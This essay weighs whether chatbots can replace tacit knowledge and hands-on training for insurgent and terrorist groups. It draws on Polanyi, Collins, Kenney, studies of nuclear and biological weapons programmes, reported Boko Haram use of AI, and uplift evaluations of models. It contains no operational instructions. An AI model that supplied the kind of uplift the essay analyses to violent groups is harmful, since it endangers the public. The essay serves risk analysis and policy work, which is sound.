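# Can chatbots substitute for tacit knowledge in violent non-state groups?

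## What tacit knowledge is, and what it would mean to replace it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person has not put, or cannot put, into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or perform surgery. Insurgent and terrorist groups depend on it too. For most of their history, their members have acquired it slowly from teachers, older comrades, or their own mistakes, some of them fatal. Chatbots now give these groups another source to consult, but researchers disagree about how far they can replace a teacher or long practice.

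"Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria, told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, as the Washington Examiner reported in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Several conditions must hold for the fighter to be right. Whatever the fighter lacked must have been something that words can convey. The chatbot's answers must have been correct, or the fighter must have been able to spot the errors. The fighter must then have physically managed to do what the chatbot described. Finally, the same accuracy must not have been available from a trainer or manual within reach, or the chatbot deserves little of the credit.

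### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up tacit knowledge in the line "we can know more than we can tell". The essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* starts from the same line. Polanyi's favourite example was riding a bicycle. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) wrote that cyclists may not know how they keep their balance, or may be quite wrong about it, and still ride without trouble.

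A cyclist who starts to tip must steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* is the angle of imbalance. At double the speed, the same imbalance requires a curve with four times the radius. This rule is easy to memorise, but memorising it will not keep anyone upright. Polanyi called such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

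The opposite of tacit knowledge, as the term is used here, is codified knowledge, which somebody has written down or recorded so that a stranger can use it, as in a manual. The political scientist Michael Kenney draws a related distinction for militants between techne, technical knowledge that a teacher can pass on step by step, and mētis, the practical cunning that comes with experience. Polanyi asks his readers to imagine learning a driving manual by heart without ever having seen a car. They would first have to match the real pedals and levers to the illustrations, then sit at the wheel and try. With practice, the text would sink to the back of the mind and a skill would take its place. The manual helps, because the learner does not have to discover which pedal is the brake, but reading it is not enough to learn to drive. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in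 tacit knowledge, since even a perfect text needs a reader who can understand and apply it.

Human teachers can't put everything they know into words either. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, thought this knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. A teacher can point and correct, but students have to work out the last part alone, and they end up knowing something the teacher never managed to say. Replacing a teacher's words would therefore replace only part of what the teacher does.

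Polanyi found experimental support in the work of the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not say which syllables they were. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result for years, then confirmed it in 1960. The experiment is thin evidence about anything as complicated as a craft, but it shows that people can learn things they cannot report.

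### Harry Collins's three kinds

"Cannot tell" covers several different situations, which the sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades distinguishing. He began in the 1970s by visiting six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which American laboratories already had working. Written instructions were available, but every scientist who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact. Some of this was know-how that nobody knew they had. For example, one electrical lead needed to be short, and scientists who copied a working design copied the short lead too, without knowing that it mattered.

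Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it has stayed out of words.

*Relational tacit knowledge* is know-how that someone could tell but has not told. For example, a grandson's attempt at his grandmother's bread fails because she never told him to warm the bowl. It did not occur to her that anyone would use a cold one, which Collins calls a case of "mismatched saliences". She could instead have been keeping the step secret, or not have known that it mattered. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers, describes such knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason" and adds that much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this kind.

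*Somatic tacit knowledge* is know-how held in the body and senses and gained by practice, such as balancing on a bicycle or typing without looking. A skilled typist who starts to think about the keys slows down. Collins believes that science can in principle spell out somatic knowledge, and that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula, though humans react too slowly to do so.

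*Collective tacit knowledge* comes from living and working in a community. A driver who moves abroad can change gear much as before, but has to pick up the local habits for getting through a busy junction by driving among local drivers. Collins doubts that anyone will be able to put this kind of knowledge fully into words in the foreseeable future.

In *Troubling the Tacit*, Amidon (2022) describes filming a firefighting crew as it searched a building in a training exercise. The crew kept stopping for five to thirty seconds at a time, but afterwards its members could not explain the stops and remembered moving the whole way through. Amidon matched the sound to the video and found that they had stopped each time the incident commander came on the radio. They had also understood, though nobody said so over the radio, that the commander meant to replace them with a fresh team, and together they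 had worked out a reply that would let them finish. No individual member had that knowledge to write down.

Most real skills mix all three kinds. Cycling to work takes balance, a feel for traffic, and perhaps a friend's remark that the saddle is too low. Collins points out that the three feel alike to the person who lacks them. Whichever is missing, the learner is stuck and needs someone who knows. This makes the testimony of armed groups hard to interpret. Militants who say they could not manage without a trainer may have needed months of coaching, or just one sentence that nobody had written down. A chatbot is far more likely to be able to replace the trainer in the second case.

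*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins moves from claims about what a person knows to claims about what the task is like. If a robot could cycle by following a formula, that would show that somebody can describe cycling, but it wouldn't help a child who keeps falling off. This objection seems right, and it applies to chatbots, because a chatbot can describe a task fully and accurately to someone who still can't perform it after reading the description. Testing what chatbots can answer is therefore different from testing what people can do after asking them.

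### What a chatbot adds to a manual

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a passage of writing, then trained further to answer questions. The user asks a question, tries something after reading the reply, and comes back with the problem as it now stands.

That last feature is the main reason to think a chatbot could convey some tacit knowledge that a manual cannot. Someone writing a manual has to guess what readers do not know, and a wrong guess produces mismatched saliences. In a conversation, the grandson can report that the dough has not risen, and a good chatbot may ask about the bowl. But the chatbot depends on what he tells it, and a beginner often does not know what is worth mentioning.

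Collins's later work supports both sides of this question. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, holds that in some senses "language contains practice". People who spend long enough immersed in a specialist group's talk can pass for members when real members question them. Language models learn from human writing, so they come much closer to that immersion than older programs with hand-written rules. But this test only requires people to talk like members, not to do the members' work.

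Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, stress that models are limited in talk as well, because they draw on what people have written, while experts at the edge of a field settle a good deal by speaking to one another in closed groups. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard method in their field. One of them called it professionally done, but they ignored it, for reasons such as never having heard of the journal or recognising a familiar type of crank. On this account, a chatbot should do worst where know-how is new or secret and best where it is old and widely written about. The limit is not absolute, since a model that reasons well can sometimes work out a fact that nobody recorded.

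A beginner who consults a chatbot must also judge its answers. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that in an exchange between a person and a language model, only the person can hold a reply to be correct or incorrect, however capable the model becomes. This is open to dispute as philosophy, but it is close to the truth for a beginner with a practical task, who decides whether to act on the reply and takes the consequences. Experience lets people notice that an instruction looks wrong. Someone who consults a chatbot because they lack experience also lacks the usual means of catching its errors, and may discover them by trial.

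### Substitutes, complements and uplift

A substitute does the work of experience or a teacher, so people need less of either. A complement makes existing experience or teaching more productive but does not replace it. Satellite navigation is a substitute for a taxi driver's memory of the streets, because a newcomer who has it can find an address about as well as a veteran. Professional knives are more of a complement, since they help a trained chef more than a novice. Substitutes tend to narrow the gap between beginners and experts, while complements tend to widen it, so the change in that gap is a fair guide to which kind a tool is.

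A tool can substitute for one kind of knowledge and complement another. Satellite navigation replaces knowledge of the streets but does not help with steering. A chatbot might likewise substitute for relational tacit knowledge, by supplying information that nobody had passed on, but only complement somatic knowledge, by making each hour of practice more productive.

Uplift is how much better a person or group does with a chatbot than with other available sources. It depends on which alternative the chatbot is compared with, so the success rate with a chatbot is not enough to measure it. Suppose 30 in 100 beginners can assemble a wardrobe with the printed leaflet, 45 with a chatbot, and 80 with a carpenter beside them. The chatbot's uplift is then 15 percentage points compared with the leaflet and minus 35 compared with the carpenter.

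A chatbot should be compared with whatever the militant would otherwise have used, which might be a search engine, a manual already in circulation, or a human trainer. Comparing it with a search engine overstates what it adds if the group has a good trainer in camp, while comparing it with a trainer understates what it adds if no trainer would have come.

### What learning costs, and who pays

The fighter's remark to Juelich was about deaths during learning. Learning also takes time and failed attempts, and a tool may reduce one of these three without changing the others. Trainee pilots still spend many hours in a flight simulator and crash many times, but the crashes kill nobody. A chatbot could easily do the opposite, saving days of searching with a quick and confident answer while the chance of a fatal error stays the same, or rises because the learner has skipped the caution that slower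 learning teaches.

A lower failure rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. If chatbots halved the share of attempts that fail, but twice as many people made an attempt, just as many attempts would fail as before. People also learn through some failures. Information can prevent mistakes that come from lacking it, but it helps much less with the falls through which a cyclist learns to balance.

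Who bears these burdens depends on whether the learner belongs to an organisation. A violent non-state group, such as an insurgent or terrorist organisation, can store know-how and pass it on by keeping notes and appointing instructors. It can let one member specialise while others do the rest, and it can keep what a member learned after that member dies. Juelich told AFP, in an interview that eNCA carried under the title *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that Boko Haram had "institutionalised" its use of AI, with dedicated units and training in how to use chatbots. A person acting alone has no one to train and no one to learn from, and what they have worked out is usually lost when they are arrested or die.

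Evidence about lone attackers transfers badly to groups, and vice versa. A lone attacker starts with less knowledge, so a chatbot has more to supply, but nobody is there to say that an answer looks wrong. A group with veterans may gain little on any single question, because someone in it already knows the answer. But when one member does get a useful answer, the whole group can share it.

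## The view that practice cannot be replaced

A useful answer can spread through a group only if it can be put into words. Many scholars of terrorism have doubted since well before chatbots existed that the most important knowledge in the trade can be taught this way. Much of their case rests on fieldwork by Michael Kenney.

### Kenney's fieldwork in Britain and Spain

Kenney spent five months in Spain and Britain, where jihadist cells had carried out the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he describes interviewing many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees and members of al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist network. He also interviewed dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts from agencies including the FBI, London's Metropolitan Police and Spain's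 Civil Guard, and drew on news reports, earlier studies and court documents. He kept his interviewees anonymous and concedes that nobody else can check what they told him. Militants willing to talk to an American academic may also be atypical, but the court documents give some independent support to his account of the main plots.

Kenney argues that techne, the part an instructor can teach step by step, is the same everywhere, so a recruit can learn it at a camp in Pakistan, in a farmhouse outside Madrid or from an online manual. Mētis, the part learned through practice, varies from place to place. Someone can spend years as a guerrilla in Afghanistan without learning how to live unnoticed in a European city.

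Kenney's most striking example is two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. They had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots. In southern California they needed help from English-speaking residents even to rent a flat, let alone to learn English and finish flight training. Al-Qaeda gave the pilots' roles instead to three men who had lived in Germany for years. The London bombers, by contrast, had grown up in Britain. Two of them had trained in Pakistan, but Kenney thinks this merely complemented what they already knew from living there. Most of the Madrid group had settled in Spain long before the attack, and several had worked in the drug trade, which gave them contacts and experience of breaking the law.

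Militants have to practise to gain more mētis, but practice attracts attention. Some trainers therefore let students fire a weapon only on the last day of a course, which keeps the course secret but leaves the students unpractised. They then make mistakes that an alert police officer can spot. This dilemma gets worse as the police become more vigilant.

In a 2009 interview summarised in the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn*, Kenney said that "sheer sloppiness" and basic mistakes had riddled both the London and Madrid attacks. This corrects the image of the super-terrorist, as he intended. But it also counts against the strongest reading of his argument, because the sloppy attackers still killed many people. Mētis may be hard to acquire, but some groups have evidently carried out deadly attacks with little of it.

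### The Internet as a training camp

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, disputed the view, held by many commentators in the 2000s, that the Internet had made physical training camps unnecessary. He granted that militants could share much techne online, along with religious and ideological material, but he thought the Internet was a poor way to pass on experience. He suggested this was one likely reason al-Qaeda had not used it more for training.

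In *The Internet*, Stenersen (2008) found a vast amount of training material on jihadi websites but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to train anyone online. She concluded that the Internet was a "resource bank" that self-radicalised sympathisers mostly ran and used themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations reported one expert's opinion that the gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 could not have done so without instruction in a physical camp.

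Kenney's inference is reasonable but not secure. An organisation might neglect online training because it does not work, because it fears surveillance, or because it still has camps. Stenersen's later *‘Bomb-making for Beginners’* suggests that there was demand for it. She examined "e-learning courses" in which online jihadists tried to teach others. Few people took an active part, but the courses attracted wide interest, and she thought that sympathisers would want more of them.

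### Weapons scientists and what they could not write down

Sociologists who studied state weapons programmes reached similar conclusions about people with far more money and education than militants have. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons depend on know-how held by people. If the designers died without training successors, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. A state that wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to looking up how to make them.

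Their best evidence comes from states that tried to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the most sophisticated in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority. Even so, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, as the two sociologists wrote in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on that project.

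The comparison is rough, since the Soviet Union also had to produce the bomb's fuel in a country wrecked by war, and nobody can say how much of the four years that accounts for. MacKenzie and Spinardi also give evidence closer to the question about chatbots. By the 1990s, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement, though few experts would tell an interviewer that software could do their job. They also said that only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced.

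The pair also cautioned that their findings did not rule out a crude device, built reasonably quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. Later users of their work tend to leave out this caveat. The pair's argument is about reproducing a sophisticated design, which an insurgent group rarely wants.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes a parallel argument about biological weapons. Her *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes their development as slow and expensive, with results that rarely match expectations however much a state spends. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes, and she described some of the results on the Hear This Idea podcast (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*). One Soviet institute recruited leading specialists from a nearby university,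 and they still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from an older institute. The Americans, who had started with nobody to teach them, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

These numbers are recollections of different programmes, and the two groups may have meant different things by knowing enough. If the numbers are even roughly right, experience takes years to build, but a good teacher saves a great deal of time. People who think a chatbot resembles a teacher could therefore cite them too.

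She also asked veterans whether terrorists could do what they had done. At first they said it would be easy. But as she had them go through the process stage by stage, they kept remembering more things the terrorists would need to know, and they eventually conceded that it was not so simple. An interviewer who looks for difficulties will probably find some, but the exercise suggests that experts easily forget what they know.

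Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies this argument to AI. Her main case is a Soviet weapon designed at an institute in Russia and produced at a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The factory had extensive written protocols, yet production took five years. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three additional years of testing, and the result differed from the original.

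From such cases she concludes that tacit knowledge sits in several "reservoirs". Individuals have their own, some of it unconscious. Teams have know-how that no single member has and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits of work that help or hinder learning. Covert programmes usually begin with little expertise. Because they have to hide, they tend to manage their people in ways that make learning harder, so their laboratories face the same dilemma Kenney describes.

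She doubts that AI will break this barrier, first because beginners have trouble judging its answers. Recent experiments have found critical errors in AI-generated protocols that a non-expert would miss. She adds that even perfect instructions would not give the reader manual skill or the judgement to adapt a procedure to local conditions. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but they would still have to test the solutions themselves. She therefore sees a chatbot as at most a complement to practice. She thinks analysts who disagree have redefined tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that someone could write down, which covers only what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

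### The argument applied to chatbots

In May 2026, three researchers at Coventry University's Protective Security Lab made the most developed case that generative AI, which includes chatbots, has not transformed terrorism. They start from the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, which is what an environment offers to a creature that uses it. A tree can offer food, shelter or a view, depending on the creature. What a technology offers likewise depends on both its users and its design, and terrorists have often found uses that no designer had in mind.

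People can also be wrong about what a tool lets them do. A handle on a door that opens only with a push is a false affordance, an apparent use that doesn't exist. Chatbots seem especially likely to cause this mistake, because a fluent, confident answer to a practical question gives readers the impression that they can now do the task, and only an attempt will show whether they can.

The Coventry researchers reduced two existing checklists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, nineteen items in total, to three tests. Capability is what the tool can do, or what its users believe it can do. Availability is how easily they can access it. Effect is what it achieves, physically and in people's minds. The researchers admit that nobody has validated either checklist.

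Chatbots easily meet the test of availability, since most are cheap or free and simple to use. The researchers note that only 13 per cent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 per cent in Mozambique were online in 2025, and both countries face severe terrorist threats. But a group needs only one member with a connection, so low internet use is less of an obstacle than it seems. On capability, the researchers accept that chatbots speed up propaganda and research on targets, but they found little evidence that a group could turn a chatbot's answer into a workable new method of attack. On effect, they found no sign that AI propaganda recruits more people than older propaganda.

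They also argue from history that terrorists have been quick to take up new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but mostly use what is cheap and close to hand for violence. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They note that guns and several types of bomb account for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Most groups are conservative about weapons because experiments cost money, attract surveillance and can humiliate a group if they fail.

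Officials have repeatedly expected more exotic attacks. Fear that weapons of mass destruction would reach terrorists was a major part of the justification for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2009 Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda and others wanted to launch cyber-attacks on the United States. Attackers have since killed people with knives and vehicles, but the Coventry researchers know of no destructive cyber-attack in that time that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

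This is a good reason to distrust the next forecast of catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that chatbots make ordinary fighters somewhat better with ordinary weapons, because the earlier alarms were about catastrophe. Militants' preference for cheap and familiar tools may even support that claim. Byman and Subrahmanian observe that terrorists usually adopt technologies that are already commercially available and widely used, and chatbots are now both. Wells (2025) found in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that adoption was slow and experimental, and knew of no public case in which generative AI gave attackers something they would have struggled to get elsewhere. But he also expected militants to use it more as its general use grew.

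### Whether the argument holds for a tool that answers questions

Kenney's 2010 finding was about an Internet that militants mostly read. A chatbot can also answer a reader who is stuck, so it may now supply part of what he found missing. Mētis, as he uses it, covers both the feel for a weapon that comes from handling it and the local knowledge that al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar lacked in California. A chatbot can supply some of that local knowledge, for example by translating a letter or explaining how tenancies work. It could have dealt with some of what defeated the two men, but it could not have given them the ease of someone who had lived in the West for years.

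Kenney's argument also applies to teaching in person. The students who fired a weapon on the last day of their course had an experienced teacher who could answer questions and watch what they did, but they still left without the skill because they had not practised. A chatbot cannot watch a learner's hands, so it seems unlikely to do better. Similarly, the Stepnogorsk staff needed the designers beside them, and even then the factory needed years of testing.

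The Coventry researchers have a different problem, because their article appeared about two months before the main field study of an armed group's use of AI, Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that adoption had been "faster, more extensive, and more systematic" than she had expected. Her interviews covered 2023 to mid-2025, so the group was already using chatbots for more than propaganda while analysts were reporting little sign of it. Researchers can count propaganda because it appears online, but most of what happens in a camp does not. Her findings contradict the claim that terrorists were barely using chatbots operationally, at least for Boko Haram.

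The claim about skill has held up better. In the Lawfare podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said her interviewees described false answers, and deaths during experiments in which members had apparently followed a chatbot's instructions. She could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or people had carried them out badly. The interviewees also saw their shortage of technically skilled people as the main limit on what they could do with AI, which is roughly what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted.

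Byman and Subrahmanian hold a more moderate version of the view. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor tradecraft, and they judge that AI cannot remove those causes or replace an organisation. But they also think it can help people work through problems one attempt at a time, and they expect it to make the less skilled modestly more competent.

Kenney and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley give good reasons to think that militants and weapons scientists cannot do without practice, but neither measured how much practice a good explanation saves. Suppose a chatbot's advice lets a learner succeed after ten attempts instead of thirty. The learner still needs practice, but avoids twenty attempts and the risk of injury or discovery that comes with each.

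## The view that chatbots shorten the learning

Analysts who expect chatbots to shorten militants' learning think that many attempts fail because nobody mentioned some small point. In those cases one sentence at the right moment may be enough, and they think a conversation finds that sentence far more easily than a document does. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, writes in an assessment of AI and biology that models can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". Taken literally this is too strong, since nobody learns to balance on a bicycle by reading a screen. A more careful version grants that learners still have to practise and asks how much of their practice time is spent on mistakes that words could have prevented.

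### What a conversation adds

Suppose someone is repairing a washing machine with a manual in a language they cannot read. A chatbot can translate the manual and explain its terms to a beginner, using simpler words if the first explanation isn't understood. If the user reports that a part is not where the diagram shows it, the chatbot can change its advice. If the machine still leaks after the repair, the chatbot can review the steps the user took and suggest the most likely mistake.

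Translating and simplifying are the least disputed of these functions, and they have little to do with tacit knowledge, because someone had already written the knowledge down, though not in a form the reader could use. The other functions are closer to teaching, because a useful reply depends on facts about the learner that a manual's author could not have known.

Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that reviewing failures matters most. Readers cannot find out from a manual why their attempt did not work, but they may be able to find out from a capable model. Klempner compares would-be attackers with "vibe coders", people who know little programming but now build working apps by describing what they want. This comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a failed program usually produces an error message that the user can paste into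 the chat, and the user loses almost nothing by trying again. Someone with a leaking washing machine, by contrast, has to notice where the water is coming from and describe it. Klempner also works for Alice, an AI safety company with a commercial interest in the danger being real.

### How much of the know-how could be told

The theoretical basis for this view is Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. If beginners mostly lack the relational kind, which someone could have told them, a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be able to supply it.

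Collins and Thorne are sceptical about language models in other respects, but they describe a process that supports this view. In their account, a successful way of working usually starts as a habit within a small group, spreads by talk, and reaches print only later. Early laser builders, for example, copied the short electrical lead from a working design, and the written explanation came afterwards. For an old craft, much of what newcomers once had to hear from a colleague is probably in print somewhere, even if no single reader would find it all. But Collins and Thorne add that new relational knowledge keeps appearing as a field moves on, so the written record never fully catches up.

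Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and dispute that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. Their paper, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed technically complex work for an attack, along with past efforts to document difficult laboratory procedures. From these they list what makes technical projects succeed, and they argue that models can describe those things in words. They then talked with three models released in 2024 and judged their guidance accurate.

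Their list usefully corrects the view that tacit knowledge is a single impassable obstacle. But one man's success is poor evidence of how often people like him fail, and the conversations tested only what models can tell a user. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that such arguments reduce tacit knowledge to a set of tips is a reasonable objection here.

Neither side in that dispute had tested whether a model can put into words what experts themselves cannot. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this in mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They used 700 short exchanges in which a child aged roughly six to eleven made a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o read examples of these and wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared its guidance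 with a three-step framework that earlier researchers drew from interviews with expert tutors.

About 450 people with no experience tutoring mathematics then responded to new student mistakes, each using one version of the guidance or none. Those given steps drawn from the experts' actual replies came closer to expert quality than those given the experts' own description of their method. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the researchers checked its scores against experienced tutors' ratings. So a model can sometimes recover know-how that experts could not articulate, which is a stronger result than the relational argument requires.

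The conditions were favourable, though, because the model had a record of experts at work and the skill consisted of choosing words. The model mainly captured how the experts phrased things. An armed group that kept a similar record of its best instructors could perhaps use a model in the same way, but a member who only asks a public chatbot a question doesn't get that benefit.

The best evidence that this kind of help can replace months of experience comes from an ordinary workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,179 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34 per cent more problems an hour, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Agents with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six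 months and no assistant. The version published in 2025 reported an average gain of 15 per cent and small declines in quality among the most skilled.

A substitute produces this pattern, in which beginners catch up with veterans. When the software broke down, agents still did better than they had before it arrived, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely, so they had apparently learned from it and not just copied it. The result is hard to apply to an insurgent camp, because the agents did all their work in text, found out within minutes whether a customer was satisfied, and came to little harm from a bad suggestion. But it does refute the claim that software can never pass on know-how gained on the job.

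### Practice, with fewer attempts

Holders of this view accept that somatic knowledge, the physical skill of the hands and senses, takes practice, but they claim that chatbots reduce how much is needed. A beginner potter, for example, makes a good pot only if the method is right and their hands can carry it out. Suppose the method is right one time in four and the hands manage it one time in five. The chance of a good pot is then ¼ × ⅕, or one in twenty, so the beginner will need twenty attempts on average. If a chatbot makes the method right every time, the average falls to five, and only better hands can reduce it further.

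The calculation is crude because real learners improve as they go, but it shows how people can accept everything Kenney wrote about practice and still think chatbots matter a great deal. When a failed attempt can kill, avoiding fifteen attempts may matter more than the fact that five are still needed.

Klempner adds that people are less likely to give up when they fail less often. Under the rule in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. If advice cut the effort to a quarter, as in the potter's case, about four times as many would carry on. Klempner sees this, along with a model's help with troubleshooting, as a reason to think that extremists' capability will no longer reliably lag behind their intentions.

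People are unlikely to follow such a simple rule in deciding whether to persist, and Klempner applies it mainly to those acting alone. More than half of the lone actors in one study of plots between 1990 and 2012 were socially isolated, and for them a chatbot may stand in for a partner or mentor. Members of an armed group already have comrades to encourage them and commanders who may not let them stop. By the same rule, a chatbot that gives bad advice adds failures and should lead more people to give up.

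People who hold this view pay the least attention to collective tacit knowledge, the sense of how things are done in a particular community. A chatbot can describe a city's customs, but knowing which ones can safely be ignored on a given day seems to require living there. None of the evidence about tutoring or customer support is relevant to this kind of knowledge.

### The search-engine objection

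Many sceptics reply that the information was already on the Internet, so a chatbot saves at most some searching. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the Internet, answered them in an August 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy.

Hadley's team put questions to 27 models, then used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They defined uplift as whatever the model provided beyond that. By this standard, about a third of the answers gave meaningful help. This comparison is fairer than assuming that anything posted online is available to everyone, because a page that a beginner would never find, or would not recognise as relevant, does not help that beginner.

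Hadley also argues that the objection "imagines a single decisive disclosure", a paragraph that makes an incapable person capable. He thinks help usually accumulates instead. Over a long exchange, a chatbot may correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt, or simply make the user feel that somebody takes the project seriously.

If a project has five stages that must all go right, and a beginner has a 50 per cent chance at each, the project will succeed about 3 per cent of the time. If advice raises the chance at every stage to 60 per cent, the project will succeed nearly 8 per cent of the time, about two and a half times as often, even though no single answer looked decisive.

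By the same arithmetic, small gains can add up to very little. If one of the five stages requires practised skill and a beginner has a one-in-a-hundred chance of completing it, advice on the other four raises the overall chance only from about 6 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000, which is double but still negligible. Whether cumulative gains matter therefore depends on whether there is a stage that advice can barely improve, and Hadley's argument leaves that question open.

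His test does not measure accumulation either, because the models answered each question once, with no follow-up. Some of what he describes, such as encouragement, concerns people drifting into extremism on their own and has nothing to do with skill. He says he puts the most weight on that problem.

The milder claim, that small improvements add up over time, has wider support. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute about Islamic State, think AI only moderately worsens the more likely scenarios, but they note that small efficiencies can compound into large effects. Byman and Subrahmanian, in a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, expect the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both pairs are forecasting, and neither measures how fast the gains build up.

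### Cheap tools and ordinary weapons

The Coventry researchers argued in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a language model running on a group's own computer is close to an ideal tool by these criteria, and that no company can monitor or withdraw it.

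This criticism seems fair. The sceptics' history is about groups that turned down complicated weapons, but a chatbot is not a weapon and can help with whatever a group already uses. Hadley's version is a little weaker on price. He concedes that the largest models are too big for an individual's home hardware, and Klempner notes that freely downloadable models lag behind the leading ones, most of all on the hardest tasks. A group may therefore have to choose between a private model and the most capable one.

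Hadley also accepts that organisations everywhere are slow to adopt AI and that terrorist ones are not obviously quicker to do so. A group can go years without using a tool that suits it well.

If chatbots mainly improve what groups already do, the danger lies in ordinary military know-how. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues this in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026). AI companies have focused on keeping their products from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Brobst does not object to that, but points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and conventional explosives, and that many attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics. Better information could reduce both problems. He cites the recent study of Boko Haram as a sign that this has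 begun.

Brobst's historical evidence is weaker than his argument. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, and the Boston Marathon attack killed 5 in 2013, by his count. He attributes the difference to better access to information. But he also says the Oklahoma attackers learned partly from military training, which provides supervised practice as well as facts. The Boston attackers had written instructions too. The two cases fit Kenney's view at least as well as Brobst's.

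Brobst also describes a hypothetical scenario in which militants capture a weapon they do not know how to use and have an AI system translate its manual. He says each step is possible. The translation is the easiest step to believe, but an invented case cannot show whether the militants would then operate and maintain the weapon well, which is the kind of question Polanyi raised with his example of the driving manual.

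### Whether a beginner can tell good advice from bad

This view assumes that the advice is right, or that the learner notices when it is wrong. Collins once asked ChatGPT who he was. Of the six books it listed under his name, one had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's. The style gave a reader unfamiliar with his work no reason to doubt any of it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier": users cannot easily check an answer that comes without sources, and when the model does cite sources, it may misrepresent them.

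Chatbots may also make more errors when a learner's circumstances differ slightly from the usual ones, which is when a conversation is supposed to be most useful. Collins and Thorne describe a weakness called overshadowing, in which one standard answer so dominates the written record that models repeat it even when a small change in the question makes that answer nonsensical.

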